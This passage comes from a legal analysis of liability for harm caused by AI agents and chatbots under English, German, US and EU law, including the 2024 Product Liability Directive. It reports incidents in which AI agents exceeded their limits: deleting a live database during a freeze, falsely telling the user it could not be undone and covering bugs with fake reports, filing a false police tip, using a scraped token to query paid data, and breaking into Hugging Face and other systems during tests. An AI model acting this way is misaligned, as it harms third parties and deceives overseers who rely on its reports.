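A separate offence covers anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation, even if they were allowed into the system. The offence requires a person who intends the damage, and the Act's definition of a person includes companies but not software. The Act also excludes claims for the negligent design of software, which fairly describes the freelancer's complaint.

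### Contract and its limits

A contract claim is usually simpler, because courts compensate pure economic loss for breach of contract and files don't need to be property. But the contract's own terms can limit what a user recovers. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American users excluded liability for various losses, including lost profits and lost data. They also capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. For a user who had paid $20 a month throughout that period, the cap would be $240.

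American courts often enforce contractual caps on liability. In England, a business that relies on its standard terms must usually show that a cap is reasonable, and an unfair cap doesn't bind consumers. German law is stricter still, barring companies from using standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. German courts also restrict caps on liability for breaching the most important duties under a contract.

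The Consumer Rights Act 2015 also gives English consumers a remedy when digital content damages their device or other digital content because the trader did not use reasonable care and skill. The trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. Parliament thus accepted that files can be damaged, but the remedy covers only people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade. A freelancer who used the agent mostly for work could not claim under the Act even for the family photos.

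### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. According to Vanlightly, a software engineer who writes about such failures, Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back.

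Lemkin's remaining loss was therefore small, mainly his time and what he had paid for the service, and Replit's chief executive offered a refund. The executives whose records were in the database had lost nothing. Because Lemkin was Replit's customer, his natural claim would have been in contract.

The agent's false statement could have cost more than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and paid someone to rebuild the database, he could have claimed the expense as a loss caused by careless information, the kind of claim Jake Moffatt made against Air Canada. Replit would have answered that he should have checked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick start guide already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes.

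Some users have had fewer ways to recover their data. A few days later Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was only trying it out. If the files had little value to him, the deletion caused hardly any damage that a court could put a figure on.

### Temporary loss of access

Data can become unavailable without being lost. OpenAI reported that in early July 2026, agents it was testing compromised one of its internal systems and caused an outage. The company was both the victim and the party responsible, so nobody had a claim. An outside business hit by the same outage might have lost a day's sales but recovered every file.

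Tort law is less generous when data is unavailable than when it is deleted. An English judge would probably follow *Spartan Steel* and treat the lost sales as pure economic loss, because the interruption harmed nothing that the business owned. German courts sometimes treat a complete loss of use as an injury to property. In a 1970 case, a canal wall collapsed and trapped a ship at a mill for months. The Federal Court of Justice held that this injured the owner's property in the trapped ship, but that the owner had no such claim for the ships that could not reach the mill. If an AI agent locked a company's own server, the server would resemble the trapped ship. If the company could not reach somebody else's website, its claim would be closer to the one for the ships outside. The American Act expressly covers lost availability if the access was unauthorised.

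### Altered records and false entries

Silent alteration may be the hardest of these events to litigate. Suppose an AI agent tidying a pharmacy's records changes a few dosages. Nothing is missing, so nobody looks for a backup, and later backups copy the errors. A patient injured by a wrong dose has an ordinary claim for bodily injury. If the pharmacy notices first, its main loss is the cost of checking every record, which the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act counts as "loss" because it is the cost of a damage assessment. Under the Act, the victim has two years to sue after discovering the damage. In England, negligence claimants generally have six years from the damage, or three years from when they could have known about it if that is later.

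The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes Lemkin's complaint that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports. This complaint comes closest to a real case. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in simulations, including ones published by Anthropic in which agents alter records or hide a change to code.

An AI model has put a false entry in someone else's records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip about having seen someone "matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)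 reports that the site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The tip arrived on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the officers who vet tips. Police called the delay unacceptable and, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), stressed that such cases involve grieving families.

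This caused very little damage in law. The city's only likely cost was staff time, which is not an injury to the computer under *Hamidi*, and American cities generally can't sue to recover the ordinary cost of policing. If detectives had followed up the tip, the city would have spent more but faced much the same legal obstacles. The victim's family did not suffer the kind of harm that negligence law recognises, unless a relative became ill on learning of the tip. If the model had named an innocent neighbour, that person could have considered suing for defamation.

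Other incidents in the report had more identifiable costs. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, while working on statistics for an Anthropic researcher, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the agency's database without paying the fee. The agency could reasonably claim the fee as payment for a service that Anthropic received. The unpaid fee is less clearly a "loss" under the federal Act, because that definition mentions lost revenue only when an interruption of service causes it. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified the agencies.

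### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the most serious of these incidents, the victim does not appear to have permanently lost any data. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI then identified its own models as responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). By OpenAI's account, the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

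Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators. The American Act counts the cost of this work as "loss". Hugging Face has not said how much it spent, but the $5,000 threshold would be easy to pass: five engineers whose time costs $100 an hour would reach it after ten hours each. Unlike the freelancer, Hugging Face had not given the agents access.

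A claim under the Act would be difficult because the Act applies to those who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI could say that none of its staff meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could reply that a company which runs agents to find and exploit weaknesses intends them to break into systems, even if it doesn't choose the target. Courts have rarely had to consider this argument. In a negligence claim, OpenAI would say that the clean-up bill is pure economic loss, and Hugging Face would say that the agents had damaged its machines.

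Hugging Face's customers have weaker claims. The customer records that the agents read contained only operational metadata about searches, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. Customers who followed the advice to replace their access tokens lost a little time. Whether any customer could claim for loss of control over personal data depends on the rules discussed under article 82.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four comparable break-ins, in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. CyberScoop reports that in one case, 15 systems installed a package that Claude had published, and a security firm had its credentials stolen. The firm's loss would again be the cost of responding. Because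 the people running the tests thought the models could not reach real systems, negligence describes their conduct better than intentional access.

### What insurers cover

A valid claim is worth little if the defendant can't pay, so insurance matters. American companies usually hold general liability insurance, which covers physical injury to tangible property and the resulting loss of use. Courts once disagreed about whether harm to data counted as physical damage. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a company claimed on insurance for its own property after a power cut wiped programming from its computers. A federal court in Arizona held that physical damage included loss of use and functionality. In *America Online v St Paul Mercury* (2003), customers had complained that AOL's software disrupted their computers. A federal appeals court held that data are not tangible property,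 and compared the computers to a lock that is useless because its owner has forgotten the combination, but is not damaged.

Insurers then settled the point by changing their policy wording. Since 2001 the standard American form has stated that electronic data are not tangible property, and a 2004 revision excluded damages arising from lost, corrupted or inaccessible data. Companies that want cover for such damages usually buy cyber insurance or professional liability insurance for technology firms.

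Some insurers now exclude AI as well. Verisk, which drafts the standard forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and other policies. Since insurers choose whether to add these clauses, two AI companies with similar products may have different cover. Some specialist policies cover losses caused by AI errors. If the freelancer won the full 8,000 euros, the AI company's general liability insurer would probably pay none of it, even without an AI exclusion, because the claim arises from lost data.

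### The deleted files case, figure by figure

Suppose careless design caused the deletion, the files were on the freelancer's own disk, and the agent cost 20 euros a month. A contractual cap of twelve months' fees would be 240 euros.

| Claim against the AI company | Photos (euros) | Database (euros) | Lost work (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (England), if the deletion damaged the disk | 600 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
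| Negligence (England), if it did not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer claim (England), if the use was mainly private | 600 | 2,400 | Doubtful | About 3,000 |
| Section 823 (Germany) | 600 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Section 823 (Germany), if the freelancer is a quarter to blame | 450 | 1,800 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breach of contract, without a valid cap | 600 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
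| Breach of contract, with a valid cap | | | | 240 |

The German award is reduced because there was no backup, which courts there can treat as carelessness by the owner. An English judge could reduce an award in negligence for the same reason. Section 823, unlike the English consumer remedy, protects the freelancer whether they used the agent mainly for work or mainly in private life.

The American figure is zero because the freelancer had authorised the access. If a stranger's agent had broken in instead, the claim would depend on whether the lost work counted towards the threshold. At an exchange rate of 1.15 dollars to the euro, the recovery costs alone are $3,450, which is below the threshold, but the lost work brings the total to $9,200, which is above it. The freelancer would recover nothing under the Act without showing that the work was lost because of an interruption of service.

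These figures apply only if the freelancer could recover the files. If the photos were permanently lost, there would be no recovery bill, and the photos have no market price. German law does not generally award money for the sentimental value of property, and English negligence law offers little for it either. The freelancer could therefore receive 600 euros if a technician recovered the photos, but almost nothing if they were lost for good.

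## What product liability regimes count as damage

The freelancer who lost photos and a client database might do better to sue the agent's maker over a defective product, because that claim does not require proof of carelessness. But such claims cover only the types of damage on a closed list. The EU's list changes on 9 December 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) begins to replace rules from 1985. The new rules treat software as a product, whether installed or used online, but not information, which complicates claims about a chatbot's answers.

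Article 6 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Article 3 forbids member states to offer more or less protection than the directive does. Companies cannot claim for damage they suffer themselves, but a health insurer that has paid for someone's treatment can claim that money from the manufacturer in the patient's place.

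The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with 64 recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. Recitals are not binding, but judges rely on them when an article is unclear. Most of the detail on psychological harm and lost files is in recitals 20 to 25.

### A medical test for psychological harm

Under article 6, personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Recital 21 adds that the damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health, and be of a kind that could require therapy or treatment. Judges should consider the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, among other things, so a diagnosis from the American Psychiatric Association's manual would probably also count.

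A psychotic episode meets these conditions even if the victim has had no treatment, because the condition need only be one that could require it. The recital sets no minimum duration, so a three-week episode that might fail the Canadian test can count. A diagnosable phobia that barely affects someone's life could fail, although the diagnosis would normally be enough in English negligence law. Dependency on a companion app raises the same diagnostic problem as in England.

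The directive does not specify when a doctor has to certify the damage. Someone who recovered at home could ask a psychiatrist to assess them afterwards, with the chatbot's transcript as evidence. The manufacturer would object that nobody examined them during the illness. The claimant could point out that article 6 mentions only medical recognition, and that a recital cannot add a condition to an article.

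Older case law suggests that people may not always have to fall ill before they can claim damages. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that an operation to replace a heart device from a group with an abnormally high risk of failure was itself damage caused by personal injury, if the operation was necessary to remove the defect. A worried chatbot user who paid for preventive therapy would have trouble using this precedent, because the user could stop using the app instead.

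Under recital 27, relatives and others who suffer because of the direct victim's damage should have a claim if their national law recognises one. A German father who became ill because a chatbot had made his daughter ill would therefore have a better chance of compensation than he would under rules like England's.

National laws may also start to diverge on psychological harm. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that the Dutch bill does not expressly require the harm to be medically recognised. Since article 3 of the directive also rules out more generous national rules, a Dutch judge would probably have to interpret the law as requiring it. Someone with undiagnosed distress could still sue under ordinary Dutch tort law, which the directive does not change.

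### Property

Property damage counts from the first euro. The 1985 directive excluded the first 500 euros, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian guide for small software businesses, lists the end of that deduction among the main changes.

There are three exceptions. Under the directive, nobody can claim for the defective product itself, which is a matter for the contract of sale, or for property that they use exclusively for professional purposes. Nor can they claim for a product damaged by one of its own components, if the product's manufacturer installed the component or agreed to it. For example, if a laptop's maker installs an AI agent that wrecks the laptop, the owner cannot claim for the laptop. If the owner had downloaded the same agent from another company, without the laptop maker's involvement, the laptop would be separate property and the owner could claim.

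A laptop used for both work and private life is covered, however small the private share, because people increasingly use the same things for both (Recital 25).

### Data

The rule for data is the opposite. Recital 22 excludes data used for professional purposes, even if they are also used privately, because covering them could lead to too many lawsuits. The directive therefore covers damage to a laptop but not the loss of an address book on it that lists 200 friends and three clients.

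The directive does not specify whether a judge should assess each file separately or everything on the disk together. The file-by-file reading seems better, because article 6 refers to the use of the data, not of the device. On that reading, the client database does not affect the claim for the family photos. If the freelancer had used one of the photos on a business website, only that photo would be excluded from the claim.

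Even the destruction of private data may bring no compensation. Under Recital 20, the manufacturer should pay the cost of recovering or restoring files, but there may be no material loss if the victim can get the data back free of charge, for example from a backup, by downloading it again, or because a company recreates the missing data itself. A private user in the position of Jason Lemkin, who restored a database with a rollback feature, could show that an agent destroyed data but would have almost nothing to claim.

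Oddly, under this rule, someone who pays for a backup service every month recovers nothing when the agent deletes their files, not even the cost of the backups, because they have lost nothing. Someone without a backup can claim a technician's bill from the manufacturer, although the manufacturer can ask the court to reduce the award because the owner was at fault.

With AI agents, data corruption matters as much as destruction, because an agent may alter a file without deleting it. If an agent tidying a family's records changed the dates of a child's vaccinations, the family would have a claim for the cost of correcting them. The cost of finding out which entries were wrong should probably count too, since nobody can restore a record without knowing what changed. Recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from destruction and corruption, and leaves leaks to the GDPR.

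The exclusion of damage to the defective product itself applies to property but not to data, so a user who kept a private diary in a defective app seems to have a claim if the app destroys it.

### What follows from the damage, and what stands alone

Once the claimant has shown damage of a listed type, article 6(2) entitles them to compensation for all the material losses that result from it. For an injured person, these include medical bills and lost income. The directive does not cap this compensation, and article 15 bars contracts and national laws from capping it. The 240-euro cap in the freelancer's terms of service would have no effect on this claim.

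Victims can recover for non-material losses, such as pain, only as far as national law allows. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany's draft followed general civil law, which entitles victims to money for suffering after an injury to health but normally not after damage to property. French judges have been more generous since at least 1962, when the Court of Cassation accepted that a man could recover for his grief at the death of his racehorse. If an AI agent permanently destroyed the only photos of someone's dead parent, a French court could award a sum for grief, while a German court would probably award nothing. The law firm Reed Smith expects such differences to last, according to its survey of the member states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

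According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not "by themselves" trigger liability under the directive. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system therefore has to use discrimination law. But consequential loss is recoverable. If a chatbot causes a psychotic episode during which the user invests 18,000 euros in a worthless scheme, that money is a material loss resulting from personal injury, provided the claimant can prove that the illness caused the investment. The user in the savings case, who was well, has no claim under the directive for the same sum.

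### The four cases under article 6

The sums below apply if the software was a defective product covered by the new rules and the defect caused the harm.

| Case | Financial loss (euros) | Recoverable under article 6 (euros) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 20,000 | 20,000, plus a sum for suffering where national law provides one | A diagnosed psychotic episode is personal injury |
| Savings | 18,000 | 0 | Pure economic loss |
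| Deleted files | 8,000 | 600 | Only the photos are private data |
| Changed opinion | 0 | 0 | No listed damage |

In the hospital case, the manufacturer could still try the development risk defence, which applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence and that Finland still does not have it. A chatbot company that launches a product in December 2026 would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known about delusions, given the well-publicised lawsuits in California.

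In the deleted files case, the freelancer recovers 600 euros for the photos. The claim for the database fails because it is professional data, and the claim for 5,000 euros in lost work fails because that loss resulted from losing the database. If the court held the freelancer a quarter to blame for having no backup, the award would fall to 450 euros.

The split is less clear if one technician recovers the whole disk for a flat fee of 3,000 euros. The freelancer could argue that recovering the photos alone would have cost the same, so the whole fee is a loss resulting from the destruction of private data. The manufacturer would want the court to divide the fee. If the court divided it by storage space, the photos might account for nearly all of it, because they take up far more space than a list of clients.

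A more ambitious argument would make the whole 8,000 euros recoverable. Several German courts treat deletion as an injury to the ownership of the disk. The freelancer also uses the laptop privately, so if deletion damaged its disk, the lost work would be a material loss resulting from property damage. A court should probably reject this, because the exclusion of professional data would have almost no effect if every deletion were also property damage. The freelancer can still use the argument in a German claim under section 823.

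If the agent had destroyed the laptop by overheating it, the freelancer would have a strong claim under the directive for the laptop and for the work lost while it was unusable. The freelancer could therefore recover thousands of euros more after a physical accident than after a deletion that caused the same loss of work.

### Which products the new rules cover

The directive applies to products that a company placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It does not cover older products, even if they cause harm after that date. Placing on the market means supplying a product in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not users pay. Putting into service covers products that someone uses commercially without first supplying them to anyone. Open-source software that people develop and share outside any business is exempt.

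As first published, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applied to products launched after 9 December, while the 1985 directive continues to govern products launched before that date. Neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the new directive's date to 8 December.

A user who falls ill in 2028 because of a chatbot launched in 2024 may therefore still have to rely on the 1985 directive. It covers death, personal injury and damage to property of a type people ordinarily use privately, if the victim mainly used it that way. It does not list data. Lawyers also disagreed about whether software was a product. If a German court had accepted the 600 euros for the photos as property damage, the 500 euro deduction would have left the freelancer with 100 euros.

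Psychological illness is easier to fit into the old rules than damage to data. According to recital 21, the new wording on psychological health clarifies what personal injury includes, so a claimant with an older product could argue that the term already covered psychological illness. That argument isn't available for data, which the new directive added as a separate item.

A manufacturer places each kettle on the market separately, so a kettle of an old design that first goes on sale in 2027 comes under the new rules. A chatbot that runs on the company's own computers has no separate units, so it is unclear whether the company places it on the market once or again for each new user. Someone who signs up in 2027 might argue that the company first supplied the product to them after the deadline. The company would answer that the definition refers to the first supply of the product on the EU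 market, which happened years earlier. The wording slightly favours the company, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

A substantial modification turns an old chatbot into a new product, but an ordinary update does not. Product safety law may define what is substantial. If it sets no threshold, article 4 requires the change to alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Under recital 40, a substantial modification can result from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, and the modified product reaches the market when the modification happens.

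Correcting a chatbot's spelling would not meet the test. A 2027 update that let a 2024 chatbot operate users' computers probably would, because the software would have a new purpose and could now delete files. Replacing the underlying model with a more capable one is harder to classify, because a company that had planned for regular replacements in its first risk assessment could say that it foresaw the change. The test gives manufacturers a reason to write broad initial risk assessments, which may be good for safety but could also keep an old product under the old rules for longer.

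A company could also update its chatbot in the middle of a user's illness. In the hospital case, the conversations lasted six weeks. If the company substantially modified the chatbot after three weeks, the user might have to show which version made them ill, unless both were equally defective.

For products under the new rules, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after launch if the defect came from software within its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Recital 51 discusses the failure to supply updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but article 11 refers to safety in general. A claimant could argue that article 11 covers a company that knew its chatbot reinforced delusions and left it unchanged.

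The victim has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable to sue. Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### Which countries have acted

An EU directive requires each member state to pass its own law to implement it. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by August 2026, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts, and the remaining twelve, including France, Spain and Ireland, had not published one. Januschewsky reports that the German parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October.

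Austria is among the countries that look likely to be late in implementing the directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and consultation closed on 12 November, but by 4 December there was no government bill. Januschewsky advises Austrian software businesses to act as if the new law already applied, because the directive leaves the legislature little room to change it.

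People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so victims may have to rely on the old law if their country implements the directive late. If a chatbot launched in Vienna on 10 December deleted someone's photos before Austria had passed its law, an Austrian court would have to apply the existing statute, although it should interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as the words allow. The victim might then be able to sue the Austrian state for losses caused by the delay, but this would hardly be worth the trouble for 600 euros.

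The European Commission can also take countries to court for missing deadlines. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes the first step, a letter of formal notice that gives a government two months to reply.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the product rules, to cover claims based on fault. It would have given claimants easier access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, had courts presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

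In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer everyone would expect to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

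Under the new product rules, the maker of a defective chatbot that injures someone will be liable in much the same way as the maker of a charger, which weakens the comparison between the two. The summer's break-ins by AI agents exposed two of the gaps that remain. Hugging Face cannot claim under the product directive because it is a company. The models that broke in were also still being tested, and a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, which would address the second gap. Stanciuc adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

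Party lines do not fully explain the dispute. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names Axel Voss, of the German centre right, among the members who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of agents.

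Reviving the 2022 proposal would not have expanded what counts as damage, because it left that question to national law. A French user in the savings case could have proved fault more easily, but a German user would still have faced the gap in section 823. Making financial loss or manipulation count as damage would require a different law.

### Lists outside the EU

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the first European directive, from 1985, and its list of damage is close to the directive's. Personal injury includes any impairment of a person's "physical or mental condition". A court would probably still look for a recognised psychiatric illness, though these words might seem to cover distress. Property must be of a type ordinarily intended for private use, and the claimant must have intended it mainly for that. There is no award for property damage of £275 or less. The Act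 does not mention data. The freelancer, who uses the laptop mostly for work, would recover nothing even if a judge accepted that deletion damages a disk.

CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland, unlike Great Britain, has to implement the new EU directive by the same deadline as the member states. Once it does, someone in Belfast whose private photos are deleted by an AI agent will have a claim that someone in Liverpool would not.

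In the United States, section 21 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers economic loss only if it results from harm to the claimant's person, harm to the claimant's property other than the product itself, or harm to another person that interferes with a legally protected interest of the claimant, such as a marriage. The section has no separate test for mental harm, so each state's rules on emotional distress matter. It also doesn't distinguish private from professional property, so if an American court accepted that the client database was property, the freelancer could claim the full 8,000 euros. The savings case fails in the United States too.

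India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 covers illness, personal injury, death and damage to property other than the product. It covers mental agony or emotional distress only when it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property, so the user's anger in the changed opinion case would not count. The hospital case fits, but it is unclear whether the Act covers the 12,000 euros in earnings, because it includes "other loss" resulting from harm and then excludes "any commercial or economic loss". Indian consumer commissions do award money for mental agony in ordinary complaints about poor service. The Act generally protects only people who paid, or promised to pay, so someone using a chatbot's free version may have no claim.

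| Product liability regime | Mental illness | Distress alone | Deleted data | Pure economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 2024 | Covered if medically recognised | Not covered | Private data only | Not covered |
| EU directive of 1985 | Covered if national courts treat it as personal injury | Not covered | Not listed | Not covered |
| UK Act of 1987 | Covered | Probably not covered | Not listed | Not covered |
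| US Restatement, section 21 | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Not listed | Not covered |
| Indian Act of 2019 | Covered as illness | Not covered | Not listed | Not covered |
| US AI LEAD Act (bill) | Covered | Covered, perhaps only if serious | Depends on whether data are property | Apparently covered |

The widest definition is in the AI LEAD Act, which the US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue the developers in federal court. Its definition of harm includes psychological anguish, emotional distress and the distortion of a person's behaviour in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It also appears to include financial and reputational injury, which would cover the whole 18,000 euros in the savings case.

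The phrase about distorted behaviour comes closest, among these definitions, to covering the changed opinion case. American judges already use "highly offensive" in privacy claims, where it excludes minor intrusions. A court might well find it highly offensive for a chatbot to mislead someone for a hidden purpose, but the user would also have to point to changed behaviour, such as a vote or a donation. An opinion the user never acted on may not be enough. It is unclear whether "highly offensive" also limits claims for ordinary distress.

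The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

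## When words from an AI system count as a product

A claimant who proves a listed kind of damage can still lose under a product liability regime if information caused the damage. The freelancer with the deleted files avoids this problem because the agent's commands ran on the laptop and removed the photos. The user in the hospital case faces it because the chatbot only produced text, and American and European judges have refused to treat the text of books and newspapers as a product.

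### Mushrooms and horseradish

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected all their claims.

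Judge Sneed distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. He accepted that strict liability, which makes businesses bear the cost of accidents without proof of carelessness, can discourage innovation even in ordinary goods. He thought safer goods justified that effect, but he did not think it was acceptable for ideas, because people who might have to pay for an honest mistake could decide not to write at all. The claimants suggested limiting strict liability to books of instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges doubted that anyone could draw that line.

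The claimants' better argument was that several American courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. He accepted that a compass can injure someone by leading them over a cliff as well as by exploding. He also suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be comparable to a compass. That remark was only an aside, but claimants in AI cases can now make good use of it.

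The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended a horseradish poultice for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. The mistake did not make the newspaper defective because it had nothing to do with how the newspaper was presented or used.

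According to Mondaq, some Austrian and German lawyers thought before *Krone* that a book could be defective only if the object itself was dangerous, for instance because it had a toxic cover, while others wanted liability to reach further. The case note *Product Liability for Information products?* accepts the result in *Krone* but not all of the arguments for it.

The Court of Justice pointed out that the Austrian reader could still have sued for carelessness. The mushroom hunters' claim for carelessness failed because the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. An AI company would have more trouble with that defence, since its chatbot's answers have no outside author. The Ninth Circuit also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, and cited a magazine that had examined a product and given it a seal of approval. A company that advertises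 its chatbot's medical answers as checked by doctors would be in much the same position as the magazine.

### Recital 13 and article 4

Article 4 of the EU's 2024 directive includes software in the definition of a product. Recital 13 mentions AI systems by name and treats their developers as manufacturers. But it excludes information, including "the content of digital files", such as media files and e-books, and mere source code. The directive does not define information, and a chatbot's answer could plausibly count as either a product or information.

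An AI company would argue that a chatbot's answer is content rather than a product. The user reads it, thinks about it and decides what to do, as the newspaper reader did with the horseradish advice. An e-book containing the same sentence is outside the directive, and it would be odd if a reader's rights depended on which app displayed the words. This reading fits best when the chatbot repeats a published mistake, or when the harm came from a single answer that anyone could have received.

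The claimant would argue that the answer is the software in operation. Recital 13 justifies covering software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a language model produces an answer only by running. The exclusion refers to the content of files, but no file containing the answer existed before the user asked. *Krone* also helps the company less than it seems to, because answering questions is the main thing a chatbot does, whereas health advice is not a characteristic of a printed newspaper.

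Two other recitals support the claimant. Under recital 17, a continuous supply of traffic data, which is surely information, counts as a component of the navigation system that uses it. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The company could reply that recital 17 is an exception for services a product needs in order to work, which suggests that information is normally excluded.

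If a chatbot copies "hours" from the newspaper's horseradish recipe, the mistake was in the source, and the company has the better argument. If the newspaper correctly printed "minutes" and the chatbot's summary changed it to "hours", the mistake arose in the software. The claimant's case is stronger still if the chatbot repeats the behaviour in many conversations or adapts it to each user, or if the company could stop it by retraining the model. Judges have not yet had to choose between the two readings. They may well treat patterns of behaviour as software and isolated answers as information.

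Even if a judge treats the answer as software, the claimant must still show a defect, and people don't expect a general chatbot to be right every time. ChatGPT's disclaimers counted against Mark Walters in his defamation case, but under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Judges must also consider the needs of the people a product is meant for and the foreseeable behaviour of users such as children.

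### The Garcia order

The leading American ruling concerns Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

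In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all of the claims to continue. A judge at this stage must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so she was deciding what Garcia could try to prove.

The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida's case law does not define a product, so Conway looked at how other courts had handled similar claims. They generally refuse to treat ideas, images or words as products, but they have split over social media platforms. In a 2022 case, a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product, because the claimant blamed the injury on the app distracting a driver, not on any idea the app expressed.

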